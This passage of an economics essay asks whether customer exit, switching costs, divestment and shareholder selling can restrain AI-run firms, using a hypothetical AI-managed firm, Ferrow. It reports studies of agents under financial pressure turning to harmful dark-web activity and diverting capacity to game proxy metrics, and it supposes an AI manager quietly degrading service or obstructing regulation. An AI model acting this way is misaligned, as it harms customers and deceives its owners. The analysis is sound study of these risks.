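Falling revenue can also make an agent behave worse. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy of small AI-run businesses, many of which went bankrupt. They found that when agents were under financial pressure, their ways of recovering the money were often harmful, such as activities on the dark web. Hirschman expected managers to respond to lost revenue by looking for the fault, but an AI manager with a profit goal may look for any source of cash.

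Owners can create this pressure without asking for dishonesty. One test in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) puts an agent in charge of refunds at a shop. A private note says that the shop is under heavy pressure to cut cash refunds, that each one counts as a loss on the agent's record, and that the agent should avoid paying "by any means available". Many human call centers have similar targets. The note doesn't mention deception, but it makes a customer with a valid claim an obstacle to the agent's goal.

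Experiments with real customers have been too small to support firm conclusions. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with over $14,000 in sales. Customers could message the agents directly on Slack, while few big companies would let customers message their chief executive directly.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a tougher test from late 2026, three leading models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules required easy refunds. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money by the end of that time. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. A business that printed funeral programs made two sales and lost $503. Lost business could hardly have restrained these managers, because they had few or no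 customers to lose.

### Pinter's model of an AI agent that diverts resources

Even if customers never notice anything, other market prices might restrain an AI manager. Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (an institution owned by central banks), studies this possibility with a mathematical model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026).

The model has many identical firms, each owned by people. Each firm has AI capacity, A, which one can think of as computing power. An AI agent splits it into useful work, a, and an unauthorised task, b, so that A = a + b. At Ferrow, the useful work might be planning routes, and the unauthorised task might be making the on-time statistics look better without delivering any parcel sooner. The owner knows what the agent wants but can't control how it uses the capacity. The owner hires workers after the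 agent has chosen the split.

The agent chooses b to maximize

J = m(X) × Π(A − b; p, w) + f(b).

The symbols mean the following:

- J is the agent's total score.
- Π is the firm's profit before any common loss. It depends on the useful capacity A − b, the product's price p and the wage w.
- f(b) is the "proxy score", the agent's reward from the unauthorised task. Pinter sets it to ψ log(1 + b/b₀), where ψ is the weight the agent puts on this reward and b₀ controls how quickly the reward from further diversion shrinks.
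- X is the total capacity diverted at all firms together.
- m(X) is the share of profit that the agent expects to survive. It equals 1 − q + ρq, where q is the probability of a common loss, a disaster that hits every firm, and ρ is the share of output left after one.
- The probability q equals 1 − e^(−ξX), where ξ sets how quickly diversion makes a disaster more likely.

At the best split, the agent can't gain by moving a little capacity from one use to the other. If it diverts anything, this first-order condition holds:

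m(X) × Πₐ = ψ / (b₀ + b).

Πₐ is the marginal profit, the extra profit from one more unit of useful capacity. The left side is the expected profit the agent gives up by diverting that unit, and the right side is the extra proxy score it gets.

### How wages restrain the agent

Suppose agents everywhere start diverting more capacity from useful work. In Pinter's model, AI and workers are complements, so each worker produces less when there is less useful AI, and firms want fewer workers at the old wage. But the number of workers is fixed and everyone ends up employed, so the wage falls. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, which gives the agents more reason to put capacity back into useful work.

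One of Pinter's numerical examples shows the size of the effect. Each firm has one unit of capacity, output rises by 0.2% when useful AI rises by 1%, and wages make up 40% of output. With no diversion, the marginal profit is 0.20. If all agents divert half their capacity, output, wages and total profit each fall by 13%, but the marginal profit rises to 0.35. It would have risen to 0.32 even at the old wage because useful AI had become scarce, so falling wages account for only a small part of the restraint.

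Suppose ψ is 0.023 and b₀ is 0.1, and ignore common losses for now. The first capacity the agent diverts earns proxy score at a rate of 0.23, compared with 0.20 for useful work, so it diverts some. The reward for diversion shrinks as the agent diverts more, so it stops at about 1.4% of capacity. If ψ were 0.020 or less, it would divert nothing. An agent with the wrong goal can therefore still behave perfectly well, because acting on that goal would cost too much profit.

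### How a common risk undoes the restraint

Diversion also makes a disaster more likely, and a disaster destroys profits but leaves the agent's proxy score alone. An agent that expects a disaster therefore has less reason to do useful work. Its diversion adds to the risk, which gives every other agent less reason too. (If a disaster cut the proxy score by the same proportion as profits, this feedback would disappear.)

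In Pinter's example, ξ is 5 and ρ is 0.01, so a common loss destroys 99% of output. An equilibrium is a level of diversion that agents would choose if they expected that level. This economy has three equilibria, one with little diversion, one with a lot, and an unstable one in between.

| | Low | Unstable | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 35% | 87% |
| Probability of a common loss | 14% | 83% | 99% |
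| Share of profit expected to survive | 86% | 18% | 2% |
| Marginal profit before any loss | 0.21 | 0.28 | 1.05 |
| Marginal profit the agent expects to survive | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Marginal proxy score | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

In the high equilibrium, useful AI is so scarce that its marginal profit is five times as high as in the low one. Profit that high ought to discipline the agents very strongly, but they expect to lose nearly all of it. The agents have the same goals in both equilibria and differ only in what they expect one another to do. If they start by expecting slightly more than 35% diversion and keep revising that guess to match the diversion it would lead to, they end up at the high equilibrium, and if they start slightly below 35%, they end up at the low one. Pinter doesn't model how a real economy would move between the two.

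### No customer leaves in Pinter's model

In Pinter's model, the market discipline mentioned in the title comes from wages and scarcity, and workers bear part of the cost through lower wages. No customer leaves a firm, and nobody resigns. Customers don't detect the diversion, and they would have nowhere better to go because all the firms are identical.

The two mechanisms would also work in different situations. Customers can punish a single bad firm by going to a better one, whereas wages respond only when many firms go wrong together, because one small firm has no effect on them. Falling wages would therefore not restrain an AI manager that misbehaves while its rivals behave well. They would not count as steering either, since nobody outside the firm chooses the direction. Pinter suggests that future work could let firms switch between AI providers, which would be exit in the ordinary sense.

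### Too much AI, or too little?

In the model, firms may also buy too much AI. Each owner treats wages and the risk of a common loss as fixed. But when all owners buy more capacity, they bid up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and encourages agents to divert more. The extra diversion makes a disaster more likely, which further weakens the agents' interest in profit.

In Pinter's illustration, the last unit of capacity takes 0.200 units of welfare to supply but benefits society by only 0.141, and the best amount of capacity is about 14% below the market level. This result holds only if there is some diversion and the risk feedback is weak enough for the economy to settle after a small change, and it reverses at the unstable equilibrium.

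The effect can also reverse when there are two sectors. If software and electronic devices are both inputs to a final product, more AI in the device sector means more devices, so software becomes scarcer and its price rises. Useful work on software then pays better, so the software agents divert less.

In Pinter's example, agents divert about 61% of capacity in one sector (say, software) and 0.25% in the other (devices). An extra unit of capacity for software raises total diversion by 0.63 units, but an extra unit for devices lowers it by 0.02. A small tax on AI capacity in software would therefore raise welfare, while a tax on AI capacity in devices would lower it.

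Expanding the device sector raised welfare in 25 of the 27 combinations of reward weights Pinter tried, but total diversion fell in only 14. The reversal disappears if buyers can easily substitute one good for the other. A government would need to know a great deal about an economy to use this result to set taxes.

### Checking the agent's work

So far the owners have had no way to limit diversion. In an extension of the model, they can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make the proxy score harder to earn. Spending more on verification reduces ψ, and the agents divert less.

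Owners can verify too much. When all firms verify more, useful work expands and wages rise, so each firm gains less than it expected. If there is no common risk, a small joint cut in verification would raise welfare. With common risk, the same cut could raise or lower welfare, depending on the numbers.

Jointly moving a small amount of money from AI capacity to verification raises welfare when firms have already made their own best choices and there is some common risk. The shift reduces the capacity that agents divert and the chance of a disaster, without reducing useful output. But it doesn't make agents trustworthy. In one of Pinter's examples, verification cuts the weight on the proxy score by more than half, and the agents still divert 37% of their capacity.

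### One controller over many firms

Many AI-run firms might rent their managers from the same supplier. In the basic model, each agent is too small to affect wages or the common risk, but Pinter also considers a controller that runs the agents of many firms.

A controller of several firms has more reason to divert because it takes into account that diversion lowers the wages they pay, but it is also deterred by the greater risk of a disaster that affects them all. Without this shared risk, only the wage effect remains, so bringing more firms under one controller increases diversion, unless there was none to begin with.

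With common risk, whether a bigger controller diverts more or less depends on how steeply the danger rises. At the low equilibrium in the table above, Pinter's formula implies that concern about risk is by far the stronger effect, so a bigger controller diverts less. With the much milder risks in Pinter's more realistic estimates, the formula implies that a bigger controller diverts more.

### What the result depends on

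Wage discipline depends above all on the agent valuing profit. If the agent's score didn't include profit, only f(b) would remain, and the agent would divert everything at any wage. Customer discipline also works only if the manager cares about money.

If firms could hire any number of workers at an unchanged wage, diversion would not make labor cheaper, though scarcity alone would still provide some restraint in the basic model. Pinter also examines a version with constant returns, where doubling both workers and useful AI doubles output. In that version, if the wage is fixed, marginal profit is the same however much capacity the agent diverts, so prices would not restrain the agent.

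The argument about falling wages also depends on AI making workers more productive. If AI mainly replaces workers, firms would respond to diversion by hiring people, which would raise wages. Useful AI could still become more valuable, because the people who might do its work would cost more, but the restraint would no longer come from cheap labor.

As firms need fewer people, wages may restrain agents less, but agents won't necessarily divert more capacity. In a version of the model where the share of tasks that require labor falls from 65% to 55%, wages drop by about 11%, but diversion falls from 11.4% of capacity to 6.6% because useful AI work pays better.

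Nobody has measured how much capacity AI agents divert across an economy, so Pinter asked four language models for rough estimates, three times each. The models had to imagine 10,000 software firms over one year and estimate how much capacity agents would divert without common risk, how likely a common loss would be if agents diverted 10%, and how much income would survive that loss.

With the language models' central answers, the economy has only one equilibrium, in which agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity and the yearly chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. Pinter points out that the low diversion is largely an input, because it was already built into the language models' answers. In two of the 36 alternative scenarios the models also supplied, the chance of a common loss was about 68% and 83%. All these inputs are opinions from AI systems about how far people can trust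 AI systems, so they are a weak basis for concluding that wages will keep AI managers from diverting capacity.

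## When customers cannot easily leave

Lost business can restrain an AI manager only if dissatisfied customers leave, and many stay because moving is expensive or inconvenient. A switching cost is what a customer must spend or give up to move to another supplier. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces such costs to investments that work with only one seller and that the customer must repeat with the next.

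Suppose a small shop pays Ferrow $10,000 a year to deliver its orders. Moving to a rival would cost it $6,000.

| Kind of switching cost | What the shop has to do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Export four years of orders and addresses and clean them up | $1,500 |
| Retraining | Teach the staff a new system | $800 |
| Contract | Pay a fee for leaving early | $1,000 |
| Integration | Reconnect its website and accounting software | $2,000 |
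| Learned preferences | Put up with mistakes until the rival's AI learns how the shop likes things done | $700 |

Unlike the rest, the exit fee goes to Ferrow, so society as a whole loses nothing. But it keeps the shop from leaving just as effectively.

### How bad the service can get

A customer who thinks only about money leaves if the gains from moving, discounted to today's value, add up to more than the switching cost:

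g/(1 + r) + g/(1 + r)² + … + g/(1 + r)ⁿ > s.

Here g is the yearly gain from using the rival, n is the number of years the customer expects to need the service, r is the yearly discount rate and s is the switching cost.

Suppose the shop looks three years ahead and discounts at 10% a year. A gain of $1 a year is worth $2.49 today, so the shop moves only if it would gain more than about $2,400 a year. If a rival charges the same price and delivers as well as Ferrow used to, the decline in Ferrow's service can cost the shop almost a quarter of its bill before it leaves. A shop that expects to close in a year would put up with a loss of $6,600, while one that plans ten years ahead would leave if it were losing more than about $980 a year.

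Suppose 1,000 shops have switching costs spread evenly between $2,000 and $10,000, and all look three years ahead when deciding whether to leave. None leaves until the service is $800 a year worse, and half are still there when it is $2,400 a year worse. The shops with the lowest switching costs leave first, and if they are also the most demanding, Ferrow loses its best complainers early.

An AI manager could find the $800 limit by trial and error, making the service slightly worse each month until somebody cancels. It might not need to experiment, because it could estimate each shop's switching cost from the software the shop connects to. As with the late parcels, it could then reserve good service for the customers most likely to leave.

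Switching costs can be surprisingly large. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the field, cite an estimate that households behaved as if changing breakfast cereal cost them $3.43, more than the price of any brand. Another study put the cost of moving a Norwegian bank loan at about 4% of the loan. These estimates are rough because they assume people ignore how today's choice affects later ones.

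### Cheap now, expensive later

Economists have a good reply to worries about lock-in. They argue that firms know a locked-in customer is valuable and so compete hard to win her. In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model, two identical firms compete for one customer over two periods. Suppose serving her costs either firm $100 a year, and switching would cost her $30.

In the second year, the customer's current firm can charge just under $130, because she would pay $130 in total to switch to a rival that charged only its own cost of $100. Both firms foresee this $30 profit, so in the first year they undercut each other until the price reaches $70. She pays $200 over the two years, the same as if switching were free, even if she doesn't foresee the price rise.

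However, Klemperer warns that things usually go less well. Firms may spend the future profit on advertising instead of discounts. The prices also distort what people buy, as when a cheap printer with expensive ink leads people to buy too good a printer and then print too little. Most models and the limited laboratory evidence suggest that switching costs raise firms' profits. But the economist Cabral shows that switching costs can also make a market more competitive if they are low and sellers care enough about future profits.

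The reply is even weaker for quality. Farrell and Klemperer point out that a firm can exploit captive customers with bad service as well as high prices, and a contract that fixes only the price doesn't easily solve this. Suppose the contract sets the second-year price at $100, and Ferrow makes the service worth $30 less to the customer. If the cut saves Ferrow only $10, competition lowers the first-year price by only $10, to $90. The customer saves $10 but loses $30 in service, so she is $20 worse off than if switching were free.

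Even where the reply is completely right about money, an introductory discount doesn't restore discipline. It compensates the customer in advance for being stuck but gives Ferrow no reason to deliver on time once she is, and pedestrians don't get the discount at all.

New customers can protect old ones if a firm has to treat everybody alike. A firm with many captive customers then tends to charge more, so newcomers go elsewhere and its market share shrinks. Farrell and Klemperer call such firms "fat cats". But an AI manager can easily tell a newcomer from a customer of ten years and give the newcomer better service.

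### When every user would rather be somewhere else

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The effect is direct when users gain from one another, as with telephones, and indirect when they gain through another group. For example, as more people use a payment app, more shops accept it, which makes the app more useful to everyone who has it.

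Ferrow's app has both, because its customers can pay shops and one another. Suppose the app's features are worth $1 a month to each user, and being able to pay everyone else is worth another $9. A rival, Brindle, has features worth $4, and its network would also be worth $9 if everyone joined. The table shows what one user gets.

| | Everyone else uses Ferrow | Everyone else uses Brindle |
|---|---|---|
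| She uses Ferrow | $10 | $1 |
| She uses Brindle | $4 | $13 |

Every user would gain $3 a month if they all moved together, but anyone who moved alone would lose $6 a month, so they all stay with Ferrow. Even though moving costs nothing in this example, Ferrow could make its app worse by almost $6 a month, more than half its value, before a lone user would leave.

Farrell and Klemperer distinguish two reasons a group like this may get stuck. In the "horses" problem, people stay because each expects the others to stay. In the "penguins" problem, the people who would have to go first bear more of the burden of moving than they get of the benefit.

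A market tips when so many people join one network, or are expected to, that the rest follow. If a network's value rises steadily with its number of users, Brindle becomes the better choice for each person once she expects more than a third of the others to be there. Below a third, users drift back to Ferrow. Early luck can therefore decide which company wins, and a better company that arrives later may find it very hard to enter the market.

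Expectations can also make a market leader lazy. Klemperer gives the example of a firm like Microsoft. If everybody believed it could offer the best product whenever it had to, people would sensibly stay with it even if it never did. A reputation for brilliance might protect an AI manager in the same way.

A large user can sometimes break the deadlock by moving first. If the country's biggest supermarket chain accepted only Brindle, many shoppers would have a reason to install it, whatever they expected their friends to do. In theory, small users could also start the switch by moving one after another, each trusting the next to follow, but this requires a long chain of people who all reason perfectly and trust one another to do so.

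### Using both, or connecting them

Multihoming, or using several suppliers at once, can end the deadlock without anyone having to risk leaving first. Suppose keeping both apps is $1 a month of trouble for a user. She gets Brindle's better features and can still pay everyone on Ferrow, so she ends up with $12 of value instead of $10, even though nobody else has moved. Once most people have both apps, they can delete Ferrow.

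Interoperability goes further and lets the products work together. If Ferrow's users could pay Brindle's users directly, a user who moved to Brindle on her own would keep the full $9 of network value and get $13 a month in total. Ferrow would then have to improve its app to keep her.

People may wait a long time for companies to agree on common standards. Inventors had a fax system in 1843, but according to a history that Farrell and Klemperer cite, incompatible systems held the technology back for over a century, until companies settled on shared standards in the late 1970s.

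A dominant company may prefer to stay incompatible with its rivals, because compatibility lets its customers leave and takes away the advantage of its size. Farrell and Klemperer think firms probably choose incompatibility too often, and they favor careful public policy to encourage compatibility.

### How loyal are AI customers?

People who pay for AI assistants leave them quite readily. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, used American card records covering 174 million consumers to study subscriptions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each provider kept only 20% to 45% of its paying customers for a year, and switching rose when a company released a major new model. Customers cared much more about having some AI service than about which one.

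By comparison, business software companies typically kept 91% of their yearly revenue from existing customers in 2025 (Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*). The gap is large, although this figure counts revenue and the other counts people.

The card records leave out free users and companies' own accounts. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that the records also can't show why somebody left. Someone who cancels ChatGPT may go to a rival, go back to the free version or give up on AI. The switching around new releases suggests that many people leave for a more capable model. This rewards companies for capability, but they can't learn from it whether customers also object to their conduct.

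Free users may behave differently. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business describes a study of app-store data on seven AI assistants up to December 2025. The study found that big product launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, and it found little evidence that the leading assistants took users from one another. Habit matters too. Morning Consult's *The Dynamics Shaping the Consumer AI Category in 2026* (2026) reports that most consumers still default to ChatGPT when given a choice.

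Leaving may also get harder as assistants learn more about their users. In early 2026 Google began connecting its Gemini assistant to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. A user who moves to another assistant may lose these connections, along with her saved conversations and automated tasks.

### Companies that use several models

Businesses increasingly try more than one model, but they mostly rely on one. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied usage on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. The share of firms using several models in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Most of those firms still did over 90% of their work with a single model, so they seem to be testing the alternatives more than depending on them.

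Testing rival products may be enough to keep suppliers alert, because a firm that has tried a rival knows what it could switch to. On OpenRouter, the leading model usually kept first place for only a few months, and none of the top ten had existed ten months earlier. But OpenRouter's customers probably switch more than most, since they chose a service that makes switching easy.

Other results in the study suggest that many businesses don't see models as interchangeable. Open-weight models, whose trained numerical values anyone can download, cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured intelligence, but they handled less than 30% of the text. Customers may value something that the intelligence tests miss, or they may find switching too much trouble.

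Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that companies hosting the same open-weight model differ in price, speed, reliability and how much text they can handle. Older versions also stayed in use after newer ones came out. A business that relies on one host's version may therefore have to retest its product before moving to another host, even though the model has the same name.

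It is still uncertain whether most customers will end up with one supplier. *Contested Ground*, an article by the economics consultancy Charles River Associates, draws on a survey of business leaders and finds that the economics of generative AI differ meaningfully from those of earlier internet markets, where companies that started early often dominated for years.

### The QuitGPT boycott

A boycott is meant to solve the coordination problem by getting many customers to leave at once and say why. QuitGPT, a youth-led campaign, asks people to delete ChatGPT because of concerns about OpenAI's power, influence and ambitions (Caswell, 2026, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*). The campaign also objects to the company's political ties. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Donald Trump.

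By June 2026 the campaign said that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel, according to Everything-PR News' *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). This count comes from the organizers and doesn't measure how many people left or what OpenAI did in response. If every pledge came from a subscriber who paid $20 a month and then cancelled, OpenAI would lose $168 million a year. The actual loss must be lower, because free ChatGPT users can also sign and some signers will change their minds.

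The effect of a boycott would also be hard to see in the company's sales. If an AI provider keeps at most 45% of its paying customers for a year, most of them leave anyway, mostly for other reasons. The public pledges at least show why people are leaving.

QuitGPT's organizers believe the most effective boycotts are narrow and easy, according to Resist and Unsubscribe, a wider campaign from February 2026 that asked people to cancel subscriptions at several technology companies. Switching AI assistants is about as easy as a boycott can get. A boycott of a company that held people's savings would be much harder to organize.

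### Swapping the model behind a product

American companies' use of Chinese models shows how easy some switching has become. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on the subject in November, with examples including the home-rental company Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the models appeal to companies because they are cheap, easy to customize and effective.

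The committees' Republican chairmen warned that American companies could become dependent on Chinese AI models. They noted that Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to remove Chinese equipment from American phone networks, and argued that AI models would be harder to trace. The companies' own evidence is less alarming. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. The company would need six months to replace one model built into a larger system, but could stop most other uses almost immediately.

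Switching is difficult for only one of DoorDash's uses, which shows that the difficulty depends less on the model than on how much a company has built around it. An AI manager that ran all of Ferrow's pricing, routing and hiring would probably resemble that case more than the others.

The supplier of an open-weight model can't withdraw a copy that Ferrow has already downloaded, the way OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, though it can restrict access to later versions. But Ferrow's departure may not hurt the supplier. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so the developers would lose no sales revenue if the two companies stopped using their models.

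Sometimes the final customers don't know which model they are using. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Until then, a Cursor user who objected to Chinese models would not have known to leave.

### Leaving the company that runs on the model

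Ferrow's owners could replace its AI model without the shop or the app users moving anything. This gives the owners useful power over the AI manager, provided the manager doesn't choose the models itself, but it gives customers almost no power over Ferrow.

| What has to move | Ferrow replaces its model | A customer leaves Ferrow |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Stays on Ferrow's systems | The customer must export it |
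| Payments | Continue as before | The customer must withdraw her money and set up new payments |
| Trading partners | Notice little or nothing | Must be reachable through another company |
| Who decides | Ferrow | The customer |

A new model may not fix what customers dislike, either. The new AI manager might also drop the brake inspections if Ferrow tells it to maximize profit. A more honest model might treat people better, as some did in the vending-machine experiments, but customers can't choose Ferrow's model.

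Strong competition among AI models therefore does not mean that AI-run companies will face strong competition. Competition might put pressure on Ferrow's AI supplier every few months, while Ferrow's own customers cannot easily leave for years.

### Rules that make leaving cheaper

The European Union's Data Act, a 2023 regulation whose main provisions have applied since September 2025, tries to reduce some barriers to switching between providers of cloud computing and similar services. As adopted, it lets a customer start a move with no more than two months' notice and normally gives the old provider 30 days to complete it. Providers may charge only what the move costs them until January 12, 2027, and nothing after that. It is too early to judge the full effect because the ban on charges hasn't begun.

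The ban also doesn't cover penalties for ending a contract early. Suppose a similar law covered Ferrow and cut the shop's data costs from $1,500 to $300. The shop's total switching cost would fall from $6,000 to $4,800. Ferrow's service could then get about $1,900 a year worse before the shop left, compared with $2,400 now. Most of the switching cost would remain because it comes from retraining, integration and other things that can't be exported as data.

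Data portability is a customer's right to take her data with her. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people this right since 2018 for personal data they have provided, but it doesn't cover everything a company has worked out about them. Someone leaving an AI assistant might get her old conversations without the profile the assistant built from them. Only individuals have this right, so the shop couldn't use it to claim its business records.

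Telephone numbers provide better evidence that portability can work. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study of how prices changed when American businesses could keep their toll-free numbers after switching phone companies, as part of the evidence that switching costs raise profits. But a phone number is unusually easy to move, because it does exactly the same job at the new company.

Portability alone wouldn't free Ferrow's app users, because everyone they pay is still on Ferrow. They need interoperability, such as a rule requiring Ferrow to accept payments to and from rival apps. An AI manager with a profit goal would have a reason to comply as badly as it could, perhaps by making those payments slow or changing the file format every month. Klemperer recalls that Gillette repeatedly redesigned its razors so that other companies' blades wouldn't fit. A regulator should test such a rule by opening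 an account with a rival and trying to move.

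## Whether selling shares changes a firm or only its owners

Shareholders can leave a listed company much more easily than customers can, because they can sell their shares in seconds and have no data to export or friends to persuade. But every share that one person sells, another person buys, so the sale replaces one owner with another and leaves the firm's conduct as it was. If a pension fund objects to Ferrow's uninspected brakes and sells 2 million shares at $50, the buyers pay the fund $100 million. Ferrow gains and loses nothing, and its vans go out the next morning with their brakes still uninspected.

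The sale could still change Ferrow's conduct by an indirect route:

- Higher cost of capital: a lower share price makes it more expensive for Ferrow to raise money.
- Hurt managers: executives who own shares lose money when the price falls.
- Signal: other investors, or the board, take the sale as a sign that something is wrong.
- Takeover: a low price attracts a buyer who wants to replace the management.

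The new owners are unlikely to press Ferrow to behave better. In an interview with Stanford Business, *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, the economist Jonathan Berk points out that people who buy shares that others sold on principle are the least likely to care about the principle. The buyers also get the sellers' votes, and Broccardo, Hart and Zingales treat voting as the main alternative to exit.

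### How much more a shunned firm pays for money

The cost of capital is the return investors require to fund a firm. When some investors refuse to hold a firm's shares, the price has to fall until others are willing to hold more. These buyers earn a higher return on what they paid, and the firm has to offer the same return when it next sells shares. This higher cost of capital means some projects are no longer worth doing, so the firm grows more slowly.

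Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, worked out how large this effect is. The gap that divestment opens between the cost of capital of targeted firms and that of all others is approximately

γ/(1 − γ) × MRP × V × (1 − ρ²).

- γ is the share of all invested wealth whose owners refuse to hold the targeted firms, so γ/(1 − γ) is concerned wealth divided by other wealth.
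- MRP is the market risk premium, the extra return that investors expect from shares compared with safe assets.
- V is the targeted firms' share of the stock market.
- ρ is the correlation between the returns of the targeted firms and the rest. It equals 1 if they always move in step.

The last term shrinks the result the most. An investor who already owns many companies takes on very little extra risk by holding more of one group and less of another if the two groups' share prices rise and fall together, so she needs only a tiny discount to buy what the concerned investors sell.

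For the American market, Berk and van Binsbergen put concerned wealth at 2%, the risk premium at 6%, the targeted share at 27% and the correlation at 0.93:

0.02/0.98 × 6% × 27% × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.004%.

That is about 0.4 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). If concerned investors owned 20% of all wealth, the gap would be about 5.5 basis points, and at 50% it would be about 22. They would need to own more than 80% for the gap to reach one percentage point.

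Stock market data support the same conclusion. When a company joined a well-known index of socially responsible American firms, its share price rose by about 0.24%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. That gain equals one basis point a year over 24 years.

### What a basis point is worth to Ferrow

Suppose Ferrow wants to raise $1 billion for new depots. Dropping the brake inspections saves it $40 million a year, but investors who dislike the change demand a higher return.

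| Rise in Ferrow's cost of capital | Extra cost per year on $1 billion |
|---|---|
| 0.4 basis points | $40,000 |
| 5.5 basis points | $550,000 |
| 22 basis points | $2.2 million |
| 400 basis points | $40 million |

Even if investors holding half of all wealth shunned the company, Ferrow would come out almost $38 million a year ahead by leaving the brakes alone. Its cost of capital would have to rise by four percentage points to cancel out the saving. If Ferrow needed to raise $10 billion, a rise of 0.4 percentage points would be enough, so the effect of a higher cost of capital depends heavily on how much money a firm still has to raise.

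The penalty also has to end when the firm stops the conduct that prompted it. Investors who shun every delivery company, or every company run by an AI, give Ferrow no reason to inspect its brakes, because they would shun it either way.

More expensive financing can even make a firm behave worse. *Counterproductive sustainable investing* reports that "brown" firms, those with high emissions for their revenue, emitted 40 to 75 more tons per $1 million of revenue when they showed signs of financial distress. Green firms showed no significant response. A delivery company short of cash might likewise put off maintenance.

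### If AI firms make up much of the market

Berk and van Binsbergen's numbers describe investors who avoid about a quarter of the market, spread over many industries. AI firms may be different in two ways. They could become a much larger share of the market, especially if AI managers spread to ordinary companies like Ferrow. Their shares may also move together, and less closely with everybody else's, because the same news about AI affects them all. The formula gives these results, in basis points:

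| Targeted share of the market | Correlation with the rest | 2% of wealth concerned | 20% concerned | 50% concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0.93 | 0.4 | 5.5 | 22 |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.8 | 10 | 41 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 2.2 | 27 | 108 |

The figure in the bottom row is about five times the one in the top row, so divestment could matter more for AI firms than it has for oil or tobacco. But avoiding half the stock market is a lot to ask of anyone saving for retirement. The effect of divestment depends on how many investors take part, and fewer will be willing to as AI firms make up more of the market.

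A single AI company is still a small target for divestment relative to the stock market. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. That is 3% of the American stock market's 2021 value of roughly $50 trillion, and the market has grown since.

### Higher estimates

Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices* that the formula understates the effect because it assumes all other investors are ready to buy. Many investors hold index funds, which own every company in proportion to its size and don't buy more of one just because it looks cheap. A small group of active investors must then buy everything the concerned investors sell, and they want a bigger discount for doing so.

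In the model, green investors gradually drop the tenth of the market with the highest emissions. If they own 5% of the market and half of the rest is active, the worst polluters' cost of capital rises by only one or two basis points. It rises by 18 to 24 basis points if green investors own 15% and only a tenth of the rest is active, and by 41 to 49 if they own 30%.

Two variations of the model are relevant to AI. In one, the most polluting firms are strongly exposed to a common risk, such as new climate laws, and the middle case rises from 18–24 basis points to 93–136. AI firms could share a risk of this kind, for example if one bad accident led to new laws for all of them. In the other, one of the excluded firms has four times as many shares as before, and its share price falls two to three times as far.

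Cheng and colleagues also list widely varying estimates from real markets. One study found that alcohol, tobacco and gambling shares returned 2.5 percentage points a year more than other shares, while another found that the boycott of companies doing business in apartheid South Africa had little effect on their share prices. High returns are hard to interpret because investors may demand them as compensation for the risk of lawsuits and new laws, rather than because others divested.

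At 250 basis points, Ferrow would pay an extra $25 million a year on its $1 billion. That is still less than it saves on the brakes, but it could be enough to make a moderately expensive fault not worth keeping. Berk and van Binsbergen seem right that divestment today achieves very little through the cost of capital, but their figure of less than one basis point is probably too low for a large AI company that many investors avoid.

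### The threat to sell

The best case for exit by shareholders relies on what a sale reveals, not on the cost of capital. Edmans and Manso's *Governance Through Trading and Intervention* builds on a 2009 model by the economists Admati and Pfleiderer, in which a large shareholder knows more about the company than the market does. If the manager does something that damages the company, the shareholder sells before the news gets out. Other traders suspect that she knows something, and the price drops. A manager who owns shares loses money, and if he expects this, he may behave well so that she has no reason to sell.

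Suppose Ferrow still has a human chief executive, who owns $10 million of its shares and plans to sell them when he retires next month. He wants a grand new headquarters, which would lower the company's value by 20%. The pleasure of opening it would be worth $1.2 million to him. If nobody finds out what the building will cost until he has sold his shares, he loses nothing by building it, so he does.

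Edmans and Manso ask how the threat of selling changes when several large shareholders are informed. A single informed seller holds back, because selling a lot at once would push down the price she gets. Several sellers compete to sell first, and their trades reveal more of what they know. When the number of informed shareholders is I, the share price reflects on average I/(I + 1) of a change in the company's value.

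| Informed large shareholders | Share of the damage in the price | Chief executive's loss | Does he build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1/2 | $1 million | Yes |
| 2 | 2/3 | $1.33 million | No |
| 3 | 3/4 | $1.5 million | No |

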